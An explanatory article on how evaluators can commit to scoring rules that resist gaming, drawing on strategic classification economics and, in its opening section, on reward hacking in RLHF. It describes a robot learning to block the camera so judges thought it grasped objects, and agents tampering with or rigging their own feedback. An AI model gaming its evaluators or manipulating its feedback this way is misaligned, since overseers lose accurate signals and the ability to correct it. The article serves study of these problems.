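# Committing to feedback rules that resist gaming, and what they cost in accuracy

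## What does it mean for an evaluator to commit to a feedback rule?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to earn reward based on people's judgements of its behaviour. The model can raise its reward by doing better work or by making the same work look better to the people who judge it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which a robot being trained to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object. This fooled the people judging the video clips into thinking it was grasping the object. The researchers then added thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

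That repair improved what the judges could see. Another kind of remedy, familiar in economics, changes how they score. The evaluator is whoever does the scoring, whether a person, an institution or a program standing in for people, and the agent is whoever responds to the scoring. A feedback rule maps what the evaluator observes to the score the evaluator gives. An evaluator commits to a rule by choosing it in advance for the behaviour it will induce, and by keeping to it even when breaking it would benefit the evaluator. The alternative is to wait until the work is in and then judge it as seems best. The evaluator knows more by then, but the agent can expect the evaluator to judge this way and prepare for it.

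### Why an agent would influence its own feedback

In the 2017 method, which OpenAI developed with DeepMind, the agent starts by acting at random. From time to time, a person compares two video clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and its predictions replace the rewards that the agent would ordinarily get from its environment (DeepMind, 2017). Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, then adjusts the agent to increase these predicted rewards. The person compares new pairs of clips, and the process repeats.

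Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 such choices and less than an hour of one person's time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of experience. In Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind the method, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. For nearly all of its training, then, the agent's feedback comes from the reward model, which contains only what it learned from those few choices.

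In this loop, the agent pursues a goal while its actions still shape the evidence about what that goal is. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that this makes the human's feedback a target of optimisation. Their running example is a child who takes up whatever career a parent recommends. If the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and a banker's career yields a reward of 10 and a doctor's a reward of 1, the child asks the mother. The child learns nothing about which career is right, because choosing whom to ask determined the answer. If the child then loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career follows, asking her is the worse choice by the standard of either career. A child who maximises reward still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. In a simulated version where both parents would have said doctor, the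 trained agent avoided asking either of them and went straight for the banker's reward.

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this a feedback-tampering incentive. They say it arises because the agent's actions affect both the world and the feedback, and reward depends on both. In one of their examples, a user wants diamonds, and a truthful expert has said so at the start. The agent has two moves and earns 1 whenever it gathers what the latest feedback named. An attempt at a diamond succeeds one time in four, while an attempt at a rock always succeeds. If the agent tries for a diamond twice, it earns 0.5 on average. If it first consults a fool who always answers "rock" and then picks up a rock, it earns 1 for certain, but the user gets no diamonds.

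These toy problems establish an incentive but don't show how often trained systems act on it. They do show that an agent could act on it without malice or any concept of deceit, as long as it tends to maximise reward and its actions can influence the standard that determines the reward.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate how to stop an agent from influencing the standard it is judged by. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change that standard, but if it is told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. They call a learning process uninfluenceable when the reward depends only on facts about the environment that are outside the agent's control, and riggable when the agent's choices can shift, on average, which reward it ends up with. They conclude that a process people can modify while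 it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is awkward for RLHF, because removing the incentive to rig the process then means settling a great deal rigorously in advance.

The hour-old envelope is a fixed rule, but a fixed rule alone would not have stopped the robot. Even if the reward model were permanently frozen, the robot could still earn the reward by holding its hand in front of the camera, because the trick changes the picture and not the standard. Everitt and Hutter call it gaming when an agent exploits a flaw in how the reward is computed, and tampering when it changes the process itself. A broader definition of gaming is more useful for comparing AI training with the scoring of people. In this sense, gaming means changing what the evaluator observes without changing the quality the evaluator cares about, which covers both the robot's hand and the visit to the fool. To deter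 both, an evaluator has to fix a rule that was chosen with the agent's reaction in mind.

### The evaluator as leader

The Stackelberg game is a standard game theory model for choosing such a rule. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy first. The other, the follower, then plays a best response, which is the choice that serves the follower best given the leader's strategy. The leader can work out how the follower would respond to each strategy, so it picks the one whose outcome it prefers.

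A reinforcement learning agent fits the follower's role fairly well. Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that best response is the same operation as greedy policy improvement, the step in which a learner switches to the actions it estimates to be best. Garrido-Merchán also warns that a learner may treat the other player as part of its environment only while that player's strategy stays fixed. The equivalence no longer holds when both sides are learning at once.

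Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, applied the model to spam filters. A filter learns from past mail, but spammers write new mail with the current filter in mind, so the mail that arrives differs from the mail the filter learned from. Brückner and Scheffer made the filter the leader and the senders the follower, because a spammer can probe a filter before writing. Some earlier work had instead let both sides move at once, neither knowing the other's choice. Researchers had more typically assumed the worst case, in which the adversary gains whatever the filter loses. Brückner and Scheffer objected that a fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact reverse of what an email provider wants. They also mention work in which the senders reveal their change first. The filter's task is then much easier, since it only has to fit data that have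 already changed.

The term strategic classification comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which applied the leader-follower structure to decisions about people. In its example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, so it might count books when admitting students. Parents could then fill an attic with books nobody reads. In the model, the evaluator publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting agents, and each agent, knowing the rule, can change its features at a cost. The evaluator succeeds when its decision matches the one the agent's original features called for. Acceptance is worth 1 to the agent and rejection −1, so an agent who would otherwise be rejected will change its features to gain acceptance if the change costs less than 2.

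A made-up example shows what the leader gains by thinking ahead. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.04 on the same scale, so no family will buy more than 49. If the school publishes the obvious cutoff of 101, every family that owns at least 52 books gets in. If it publishes 150, a family with 101 books will buy the 49 it needs, but a family with 100 won't buy 50, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted. However, admitted families that started with fewer than 150 books had to buy more just to reach the cutoff.

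Hardt and colleagues deliberately make the rule public in their model. They consider secrecy a weak defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. Brückner and Scheffer had defined their solution on the training sample, but Hardt and colleagues require the rule to do well on the whole population, including cases it has not seen. Their algorithms come close to the best possible rule when the cost of altering features has a simple form, as it does with books. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless a central conjecture of computer science is false.

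### Three evaluators

In the book example, every family pays the same price per book, and a well-placed cutoff undoes the gaming completely. The problem is harder when some agents are better at gaming than others, because a high observation may then reflect either quality or skill at gaming. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this case. In one of its examples, a search engine wants to rank websites by relevance, but the sites also differ in how easily they can dress up their text. The search engine's best policy depends on how far ahead it looks, and one set of illustrative numbers from the paper shows the difference between three evaluators.

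The naive evaluator fits a rule to data from before anyone reacted to the rule. In the illustration, one extra point in that data went with one extra point of quality, so the naive rule has a sensitivity of 1, meaning the score rises by one point for each extra point observed. Once the rule is in force, agents inflate their data and the old relationship no longer holds.

A more sophisticated evaluator expects inflation, so it uses the data that agents produce under the rule to re-estimate what a high observation is worth, and scores accordingly. Economists call this ex post optimal, meaning best for the evaluator once the agent has acted. Agents then adjust to the new scores and the evaluator re-estimates. If this process settles, it settles at a fixed-point rule, which makes the best use of the data produced under that same rule. In the illustration, the fixed point has a sensitivity of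 0.7. Agents don't fool this evaluator on average, because it discounts observations by exactly as much as the data warrant. But in each round it takes the agents' behaviour as given, even though that behaviour is partly a reaction to the rule.

An evaluator who commits takes that reaction into account before choosing, and might set the sensitivity at 0.6. Agents then game less, so the data become more informative, and a fresh estimate would put the ex post optimal sensitivity at about 0.75. The evaluator stays at 0.6 because agents who expected a move to 0.75 would go back to gaming more. These figures are invented, but Frankel and Kartik prove that in their model the best committed rule always puts less weight on the data than the fixed point does.

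The same contrast appears in more general form in performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) write Risk(θ, D(θ′)) for the expected error of a rule θ on the data that appear when a rule θ′ is in force. A rule θ′ is stable, their word for a fixed point, if no θ gives a lower Risk(θ, D(θ′)) than θ′ itself. A rule θ is optimal if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), its expected error on the data that it would itself bring about. The optimal rule can never do worse than a stable one, because the stable rule is among the candidates, but it is much harder to find and harder to recognise. An evaluator can check stability by refitting the rule to the data in hand, whereas checking optimality requires knowing how agents would respond to rules that nobody has tried.

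Some evaluators could not commit to the optimal rule even if they found it. For example, Frankel and Kartik expect a market of competing banks to end up at the fixed point, because a bank that deliberately underused credit data would lose out to rivals that used it fully.

### Gaming and improvement

Agents can respond to a rule by gaming it or by improving, which means raising the quality the evaluator cares about. In the 2025 survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata distinguishes causal features, where a change alters the person's real qualification, from proxy features, where it does not. For example, studying harder to reach an admission threshold makes a student a better candidate, while opening more credit cards may raise a credit score without changing creditworthiness.

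The models above deliberately leave out improvement. In Hardt and colleagues' model, the correct decision depends on the features a person started with, and in Frankel and Kartik's, manipulation produces nothing the evaluator values. That is reasonable when someone buys books without reading them, but it fits AI training poorly because the evaluator hopes the agent will change. A robot that gets better at grasping also looks better on video, so a rule that discourages gaming by rewarding appearances less may also weaken the incentive to learn the task.

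One open question is whether commitment removes the incentive to game or only reduces it. At a sensitivity of 0.6, a better-looking result still earns a better score, so some incentive remains in that model. In the book example, however, the families who should not get in stop trying.

How much accuracy an evaluator loses by committing depends on the benchmark. The committed rule is less accurate than the best possible use of the data it has, which the fixed-point rule achieves by construction. But the committed rule is still more accurate than the fixed-point rule overall, because it has better data to work with. Both are less accurate than a rule could be in a world without gaming. Commitment may also burden the agents, as it does the families buying books.

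The last question is whether an evaluator can commit to a feedback rule at all when the feedback comes from people. An email provider can release a filter and leave it unchanged for a while. In the 2017 loop, people kept comparing clips as the agent trained. Armstrong and colleagues worry about manipulation, but they still see an advantage in keeping people involved, because people can correct the reward when the agent discovers an exploit. An evaluator who made a binding promise not to react would lose the ability to make those corrections.

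## Why can an evaluator do better by ignoring evidence?

Frankel and Kartik show why an evaluator might promise not to react to evidence, even though the promise means giving something up. Their model is small enough to solve by hand.

### The model

Each agent has two hidden traits. Its natural action, η, is what the evaluator would observe if nothing depended on the observation, and is also the quality the evaluator wants to measure. Its gaming ability, γ, is how strongly it inflates its data when something does depend on them. For a website, η is its relevance to a search, and γ is its owner's skill at search engine optimisation or budget for it. The evaluator sees only one number per agent, x, that combines both traits.

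The evaluator announces a linear rule, Y = βx + β0. Here Y is the score, β is the rule's sensitivity to the data, and β0 is a constant that shifts everyone's score equally. The agent then shows

x = η + mβγ

where m measures how easy the data are to manipulate in general. A simple cost produces this behaviour. Suppose an agent values each point of score at 1 and pays (x − η)²/(2mγ) to inflate its data. One more unit of inflation earns β and costs (x − η)/(mγ), so the agent stops when its inflation reaches mβγ.

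If m = 1, a website with η = 3 and γ = 1 and another with η = 2 and γ = 2 both show 4 at a sensitivity of 1, so the evaluator can't tell them apart from that number. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the first shows 3.5 and the second shows 3, so the more relevant site is ahead. The evaluator's rule therefore affects how much the data reveal.

The harm here comes from differences between agents, not from average inflation. If websites inflate their data by two points on average, the evaluator can allow for it by lowering β0.

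### Two sources of error

The evaluator's loss is the average of (Y − η)², the squared gap between the score and the true quality. Frankel and Kartik split it into two parts:

Loss = E[(η̂(x) − η)²] + E[(Y(x) − η̂(x))²]

E means the average over agents, and η̂(x) is the best linear estimate of quality from the data that agents produce under the rule. A regression on cases whose true quality became known would find this estimate. The left-hand term is information loss, the error that remains even when the evaluator uses those data as well as a linear rule can. The right-hand term is misallocation loss, the extra error from scoring agents differently from that best estimate.

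The simplest case has m = 1, a variance of 1 for both traits, and no correlation between them. With the constant set correctly and both traits measured from their averages, the error in an agent's score is

Y − η = β(η + βγ) − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η

Squaring and averaging gives a loss of (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences in quality, and the second is the loss from gaming. The gaming term grows quickly because β determines both how much agents inflate their data and how much that inflation counts towards the score.

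A regression on data produced under sensitivity β would give 1/(1 + β²) as the sensitivity to use, and the information loss is β²/(1 + β²). Four rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss | Best sensitivity once agents have acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Committed | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 | 0.74 |
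| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.68 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.50 |

If an evaluator ignores the data, nobody has a reason to game them, so the data are perfect but go unused. A naive evaluator, who trusts the data even though its own rule has led people to distort them, does exactly as badly. This comparison assumes that the naive evaluator corrects for average inflation, and without that correction it would do worse.

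### Why a small cut pays

At the fixed point, the evaluator makes the best possible linear use of the data, so misallocation loss is zero. Zero is its minimum, so its curve is flat there and a small step away adds almost no misallocation loss. The curve for information loss slopes at that point, and in this case a lower sensitivity always reduces information loss.

If the evaluator cuts the sensitivity by 0.01 from the fixed point, information loss falls by 0.0064 and misallocation loss rises by 0.0004. If it cuts by 0.05, information loss falls by 0.032 and misallocation loss rises by 0.009. Making the cut five times as large therefore reduces information loss about five times as much, but raises misallocation loss about 24 times as much. Economists call this a first-order gain for a second-order loss. The evaluator should keep cutting until the sensitivity reaches 0.59, where a slightly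 larger cut would raise misallocation loss by as much as it lowers information loss.

The algebra shows what the evaluator at the fixed point leaves out. Suppose agents have already adapted to a sensitivity of β, and the evaluator now picks a new sensitivity b while taking their gaming as given. Its loss is (1 − b)² + b²β², and the best b is 1/(1 + β²). Setting b equal to β gives the fixed point:

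β³ + β − 1 = 0, so β ≈ 0.68

The evaluator who commits minimises (1 − β)² + β⁴ directly. For this evaluator, raising β does twice the marginal harm, because it gives more weight to the existing inflation and also causes more of it. The equation becomes

2β³ + β − 1 = 0, so β ≈ 0.59

The argument about small cuts shows only that some rule near the fixed point is better than the fixed point itself. The general result is harder to prove, because the loss curve can have awkward shapes and there can be several fixed points when quality and gaming ability are negatively correlated. Frankel and Kartik prove that there is always a single best rule, and that its sensitivity is above zero but below that of every fixed point with a positive sensitivity.

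### Two benchmarks for the accuracy cost

In the simplest case, the committed evaluator's loss is 0.289. Without gaming, the evaluator would see η directly and lose nothing. The best use of the data in hand would give a loss of 0.258, which is only 0.031 lower. Committing still reduces the loss by 0.028, or about 9%, compared with the fixed point.

The data in hand provide the easiest benchmark to measure, but that benchmark can mislead. An auditor who studied the committed evaluator's records would correctly find that the loss is 12% higher than it needs to be, and would recommend raising the sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.74. Doing this once, by surprise, would reduce the loss by the full 0.031. But if agents saw the change coming and gamed accordingly, the loss at 0.74 would be 0.370, which is worse than at the fixed point.

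That 0.031 is therefore also what the evaluator would gain by breaking the rule. It is slightly larger than the 0.028 that the evaluator gains in each round from being believed, so an evaluator who cares only about the current round will always want to break its word. An evaluator who announces a sensitivity of 0.59 but isn't believed gets little from the announcement, because agents will game for the sensitivity they expect.

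### When commitment matters most

Outside the simplest case, Frankel and Kartik use one number, k = mσγ/ση, to measure how exposed the evaluator is to gaming. Here σγ is the standard deviation of gaming ability and ση is that of quality, the trait the evaluator wants to know. k is high when the data are easy to manipulate or when gaming ability varies a lot across agents relative to quality. If the two traits are uncorrelated, the fixed point solves k²β³ + β − 1 = 0 and the committed rule solves 2k²β³ + β − 1 = 0.

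As k approaches zero, both sensitivities approach 1 and commitment makes no difference, because there is no gaming to deter. As k grows, both fall towards zero, but the committed rule's falls faster. At k = 3, the fixed point's sensitivity is 0.40 and the committed rule's is 0.33. The committed rule's sensitivity stays above 79% of the fixed point's for every k, a limit set by the cube root of one half.

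The gain in accuracy is modest throughout this range. At k = 3, commitment lowers the loss from 0.596 to 0.556 of the variance in quality, and at k = 10 from 0.80 to 0.77. The two equations imply that commitment never removes more than about 9% of the fixed point's loss when the traits are uncorrelated. The k = 1 case is close to the most favourable.

The gain from commitment depends heavily on the correlation. Frankel and Kartik suggest that it may be positive among students, since money and support can improve both schooling and test preparation. It may be negative among online sellers, if those who buy fake reviews also sell worse products. With k = 1, commitment lowers the loss only from 0.151 to 0.145 when the correlation is 0.5, but from 0.53 to 0.43 when it is −0.5.

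Commitment helps most when the correlation is close to −1 and k is just above 1/4. To see why, suppose the correlation is exactly −1 and k is 1/4. A seller whose product is one point worse than average then inflates its rating by β/4 points more than the average seller. At a sensitivity of 4, the extra inflation hides the whole difference, and all sellers look alike. At a sensitivity of 2, it hides half the difference, and the evaluator doubles what remains, so every score is correct.

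An evaluator who keeps refitting can miss this good outcome. When k is 0.26 and the correlation is −0.99, for example, gaming narrows the spread of the ratings. A regression then gives a higher sensitivity to spread the scores out again, which leads to more gaming. At every sensitivity below 3.55, the regression gives a higher one than the evaluator is using. The only fixed point is 3.55, where the loss is 0.69. The best committed rule has a sensitivity of 1.59 and a loss of 0.012.

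Few real populations can have a correlation of −0.99, so that case is best read as showing how far apart the two rules can get. It also shows that a committed rule need not be cautious by ordinary standards. Its sensitivity of 1.59 is well above the naive rule's 1, though still below the 1.68 that the data it generates would support.

### Which assumptions matter

The result depends on agents differing in gaming ability, γ. If they all had the same γ, everyone would inflate by the same amount, the evaluator would subtract it, and even the fixed point would reveal every agent's quality. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study a related problem, making predictions from data that people will later manipulate at a known cost. For some forms of that cost, they get manipulation-proof predictions by altering the training data as people would have in response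 to each candidate rule, then testing the rule on the altered data.

In *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, Gamba and Hennesy (2024) model a lender who predicts repayment from a figure that borrowers can inflate. When the cost of inflating the figure rises with the square of the amount added, as in Frankel and Kartik's model, the fixed-point and committed models are numerically similar. But when each borrower can only inflate the figure by one fixed amount or not at all, the lender's best commitment may be to make the score *more* sensitive to it than the clean historical data would justify.

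A steep enough rule can induce every borrower to inflate the figure by the same amount. The lender can then lower the constant and predict as well as if nobody had manipulated anything. This works when the figure is a strong enough predictor of repayment. When it is a weak one, the lender does better to flatten the rule and keep manipulation rare. The advice to reduce sensitivity is therefore advice to reduce differences in gaming among borrowers, and lowering β is only one way to do that.

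Information can also be lost when agents don't differ in gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik give a second model in which all the agents who might cheat face the same cost, but the test has only two results, pass and fail. Suppose half the agents are good and always pass, while the others can fake a pass at a cost of 0.3. If the evaluator scores a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, everybody passes. At the fixed point the evaluator scores a pass as 0.5, the share of good agents, but that is still worth faking for, so everybody still passes and the loss is 0.25.

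If the evaluator instead commits to 0.65 for a pass and 0.35 for a fail, the difference is no longer large enough to make faking worthwhile, so only the good agents pass. The evaluator then knows exactly who is good but ignores some of that evidence by giving them only 0.65, and its loss still falls to 0.1225. Unlike in the linear model, this removes gaming entirely, because agents here fake only when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, and the evaluator can avoid exceeding it.

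The paper restricts the evaluator to linear rules. If the two traits follow a joint normal distribution, the linear fixed point remains a fixed point even when the evaluator may use any rule. But when the evaluator commits to a rule, nonlinear rules can typically do better, as Frankel and Kartik acknowledge in slides for a talk on the paper. They defend linear rules as simpler and easier to verify or commit to.

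Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, work out what an unrestricted rule might look like for handing out a limited number of items. In a simple case with two applicants and one item, the best rule divides applicants into low, middle and high types. If both are in the middle, a lottery decides, with better odds for the better applicant. Otherwise the item goes to whoever shows the higher signal. The lottery removes the middle types' reason to exaggerate, so high types need to exaggerate less to stay ahead of them.

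Li and Qiu find that it is never optimal to leave a small amount of exaggeration in place. The evaluator should either suppress it completely over some range of types or rank strictly and tolerate it. Neither option looks much like lowering β a little for everyone. However, their evaluator also cares about the effort that applicants waste, and exaggerating is equally hard for all their applicants, so a strict ranking would still pick out the best. The lottery gives up some accuracy to spare applicants the effort. Their result is evidence that the best rule may not be linear, but not that lotteries would improve accuracy in Frankel and Kartik's setting.

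**An evaluator who doesn't value γ.** Gaming ability (γ) is sometimes worth knowing about, since a student who is good at preparing for tests may be good at preparing for other things. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, found that stronger incentives make behaviour less informative about natural actions but more informative about gaming ability. An evaluator looking for γ would therefore want a steeper rule than the fixed point.

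Frankel and Kartik also consider an evaluator who wants the score to match a mixture, (1 − κ)η + κγ. Again assuming no correlation, they calculate that with m = 1 the evaluator should flatten the rule if κ is below about 0.38 and steepen it if κ is above that. The threshold rises as the data become easier to manipulate, reaching about 0.73 at m = 10. Flattening can therefore be right even for an evaluator with a fairly large interest in γ, but an evaluator who is unsure how much it values γ may not know whether to flatten or steepen the rule.

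**Pure gaming.** So far the evaluator has placed no value on the effort behind a higher x and has ignored the burden it puts on agents. If the evaluator cares about that burden, it should choose a value below 0.59. If the effort is valuable, it should choose a value above 0.59, and perhaps above the fixed point too. Neither concern moves the fixed point, because once the agents have made the effort, the evaluator's best score is still its best estimate of quality.

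### Why a single bank cannot afford it

Frankel and Kartik treat their result as advice to use a flatter rule when an evaluator is powerful enough that agents respond to its rule in particular, as websites respond to Google's. For competing banks, they treat the fixed point as a prediction, which holds whether or not the banks know they could do better together.

In the simplest case, suppose that borrowers respond to the average sensitivity across many banks, all of which are at the fixed point of 0.68. If one small bank cuts its own sensitivity to 0.59, borrowers carry on gaming as before. The bank gets the same muddled data as its rivals but uses them less well, so its loss rises from 0.318 to 0.330. If instead all the banks had settled on 0.59, each would have a loss of 0.289, and any one of them could cut its loss to 0.258 by raising its sensitivity to 0.74 while the others stayed at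 0.59.

With fewer banks, each takes some account of its own effect on borrowers. Under the same assumptions, two banks would settle at a sensitivity of 0.63 and ten at 0.67, so most of the benefit of restraint is lost well before the market has many banks.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner generalize this reading in *Performative Power* (2022). They define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause by changing its rule. A firm with little of this power can gain little by anticipating how people will react, so it may as well fit its rule to the data it has. The paper also considers firms that have the same objective and each get an equal, random share of the population. As the number of firms grows, any equilibrium in which they all use the same rule approaches a fixed point. If the firms collude, they can reach the committed optimum.

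The number of competitors needed to eliminate a firm's performative power depends on how people choose between firms. Hardt and colleagues show that two firms can be enough when people go to whichever firm will accept them most easily. In their model, both firms end up at the lowest acceptance threshold that doesn't lose them money, and neither can raise it without losing its applicants.

Each evaluator would thus like the others to limit their use of data. Frankel and Kartik noticed the same side effect in their earlier work, where showing agents' behaviour to more observers can make it less informative to the existing ones. When a bank starts using credit scores, borrowers have one more reason to work on their scores, which makes the scores less informative also for the banks that already relied on them. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) shows that a shared intermediary can ease the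 problem by releasing only a finished score.

Frankel and Kartik suggest that more competition between colleges may mean less accurate use of test scores. They say a market could reach a flatter rule through government intervention or collusion. But collusion would give firms joint power over the people they score, which they could use to steer those people towards whatever is most profitable. That may not be what makes them easiest to judge accurately.

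## How much accuracy does a gaming-resistant rule give up, and who bears the cost?

In Frankel and Kartik's model, even the best committed rule leaves some gaming and some error. A pass mark can sometimes remove every error, as the cutoff of 150 books did, but people who deserved to pass may have to work to prove it.

Suppose the honest scores of an exam's candidates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and candidates with at least 0.5 are qualified. Passing is worth 1 to a candidate. Raising a score by d takes effort worth 5d in the same units and doesn't make the candidate any better qualified. Nobody raises a score by more than 0.2, because the effort would outweigh the value of passing.

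A pass mark of 0.5 would classify every candidate correctly if nobody gamed the exam. But everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 can reach it by gaming, so 20% of candidates pass when they should fail. They spend an average of 0.5 each, or 0.10 per candidate across the whole population.

If the evaluator raises the mark to 0.7, unqualified candidates can no longer spend enough to pass. Qualified candidates between 0.5 and 0.7 can, and they all do, so the exam misjudges nobody. Candidates still spend 0.10 on average, but only qualified ones now spend anything.

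A graded rule uses a lottery instead of a fixed pass mark. The chance of passing is 0 up to a score of 0.4 and rises evenly to 1 at 0.6. Raising a score by 0.01 adds 0.05 to the chance of passing and costs the candidate 0.05, so candidates gain nothing by gaming. (A slightly gentler slope would make gaming a clear loss.) Nobody games, but the lottery itself misjudges 5% of candidates. For example, it fails a candidate at 0.55 a quarter of the time and passes a candidate at 0.45 just as often.

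| Rule | Misjudged if all can game | Misjudged if half can | Misjudged if none can | Gaming cost to the unqualified | Gaming cost to the qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark of 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mark of 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| Mark of 0.7 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Graded rule | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |

The accuracy losses in the table are averages over all candidates when everyone can game. A pass mark of 0.7 relies on gaming for its accuracy, because qualified candidates with lower scores have to game to pass. If none of them can, it is as inaccurate as a pass mark of 0.5 is when everyone can game.

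When half the candidates can't change their scores, every fixed mark misclassifies at least 10% of candidates. Between 0.5 and 0.7, each 0.01 increase in the mark excludes as many qualified candidates who can't game their scores as unqualified candidates who can. The graded rule still misclassifies only 5%, because it gives nobody a reason to game their score.

### Raising the mark

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt and colleagues show that raising the mark is the right approach for what they call separable costs. A cost is separable if it equals a number assigned to an agent's final profile minus a number assigned to its original profile, or zero if that difference is negative. The exam's cost is separable because it is five times the final score minus five times the honest score.

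With separable costs, an agent who wants to be accepted aims for the lowest-cost profile that the rule accepts. That profile alone determines who gets in, however complex the rest of the rule is. The evaluator can therefore replace any rule with a threshold on the cost scale and admit the same people. Finding a good threshold takes little computation, because the evaluator only has to try about one candidate per example in its data.

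This method comes close to the best that any rule can do once agents respond, but that can be far less accurate than a rule in a world without gaming. When each feature takes a fixed amount of effort or money per unit to change, Hardt and colleagues' rule weights features by that amount, regardless of how well they predict, so it loses information from features that are easy to change. If the exam also included an essay that candidates could get polished for free and without effort, the rule would give the essay no weight, even if honest essays were very informative.

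They tried the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They used their judgement to set how costly each change to a message would be for a spammer. Removing a link was ten times as costly as adding a word, because spam without its link loses much of its purpose. They then calculated how spammers would respond and compared their classifier with a standard one, a linear support vector machine. Theirs did better with even a small amount of gaming, including when its assumed costs were somewhat wrong. They also built hybrids that treated the standard classifier's output as an additional feature that was costly to change, and these often gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming. The reviews were real but the gaming was simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works against actual spammers.

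For general costs, the evaluator can't reduce the problem to one number, and Hardt and colleagues prove that it is then NP-hard. Their proof uses a world where changing one profile into another costs either 1.5 or 2.5. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so agents will make only the changes that cost 1.5. These changes link profiles in a network, and accepting one profile also lets in everyone linked to it. Deciding which profiles to accept then becomes as hard as a standard logic puzzle, even if the evaluator knows the right decision for every profile.

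The proof covers only evaluators who want to get within a tiny margin of the best rule, one that shrinks as the number of possible profiles grows. It doesn't rule out finding a rule within, say, one percentage point of the best. Hardt and colleagues also describe intermediate cases, where an agent can choose the easiest of several separable ways to change. Their method still works, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of ways.

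### Passing people by chance

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that deciding partly at random can help an evaluator when agents game the rule, though it doesn't help when they don't. In one example, scores are either high or low. Half the population is qualified and has the high score, and the other half can reach it at a cost of 0.5. Any rule without randomness is right about only half the people. If the evaluator always passes the high score and passes the low one half the time, nobody gains by raising their score, and the evaluator is right 75% of the time.

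The fixed rule fails there because the evaluator can't require a higher score. The exam has the same problem if only candidates with at least 0.9 are qualified. To keep everyone else out, the pass mark would have to be 1.1, which is higher than anyone can score. A pass mark of 1.0 lets in everyone from 0.8 upwards and gives the wrong result for 10% of candidates. A lottery in which the chance of passing rises from 0 at 0.8 to 1 at 1.0 gives the wrong result for 5%.

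Braverman and Garg judge rules by efficiency, which is accuracy minus the cost of gaming to qualified people. In the original exam, where everyone can game, efficiency is 0.80 for a mark of 0.5, 0.90 for a mark of 0.7 and 0.95 for the graded rule. They prove that there is always a rule that stops all gaming and is at least as efficient as any other, if moving to a less qualified profile is free and a direct move never costs more than the same move in stages.

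The proof works by giving people the same net benefit they would have got from gaming, without their having to game. Under a mark of 0.7, a candidate at 0.6 spends 0.5 to pass for certain. The evaluator could instead pass that candidate half the time at a score of 0.6, which is worth the same to them. For qualified people, the lost accuracy equals the saved cost. Unqualified people who would have gamed their way in now pass less often, which is pure gain. Applied to everyone, this change replaces the 0.7 mark with a lottery in which the chance of passing rises from 0 at a score of 0.5 to 1 at 0.7. Efficiency stays at 0.90. Shifting that range down by 0.1 gives the graded rule and raises efficiency to 0.95.

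This result assumes that a cost of 1 to a qualified person is as bad as one misjudgement. Braverman and Garg note that it fails if the evaluator gives those costs any less weight. In the exam, the 0.7 mark beats the graded rule once the evaluator counts candidates' costs at less than half their value. An evaluator who cares only about accuracy would choose the 0.7 mark and let the gaming continue.

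The graded rule is also hard to stick to. Since nobody games, the evaluator sees everyone's honest score and could misjudge nobody by switching to a mark of 0.5 after the exam. If candidates expected that switch, the evaluator would again misjudge 20%. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their model, the evaluator will want to deviate from any randomised rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule.

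When everyone can game, the evaluator doesn't need to promise to keep the 0.7 mark. All the qualified people, and only they, show at least 0.7, so the evaluator has no reason to change the mark afterwards. The committed rule is therefore also a fixed point, which never happens in Frankel and Kartik's linear model.

Braverman and Garg mention two more obstacles to lotteries. The law may require an institution to treat identical applicants identically, and people may apply to several institutions, which changes their odds. If two schools run the graded rule separately on the same exam score, a candidate who moves from 0.4 to 0.5 gains a 75% chance of getting into at least one. That exceeds the move's cost of 0.5, so gaming is worthwhile again, and the schools would have to coordinate on a flatter rule to prevent it.

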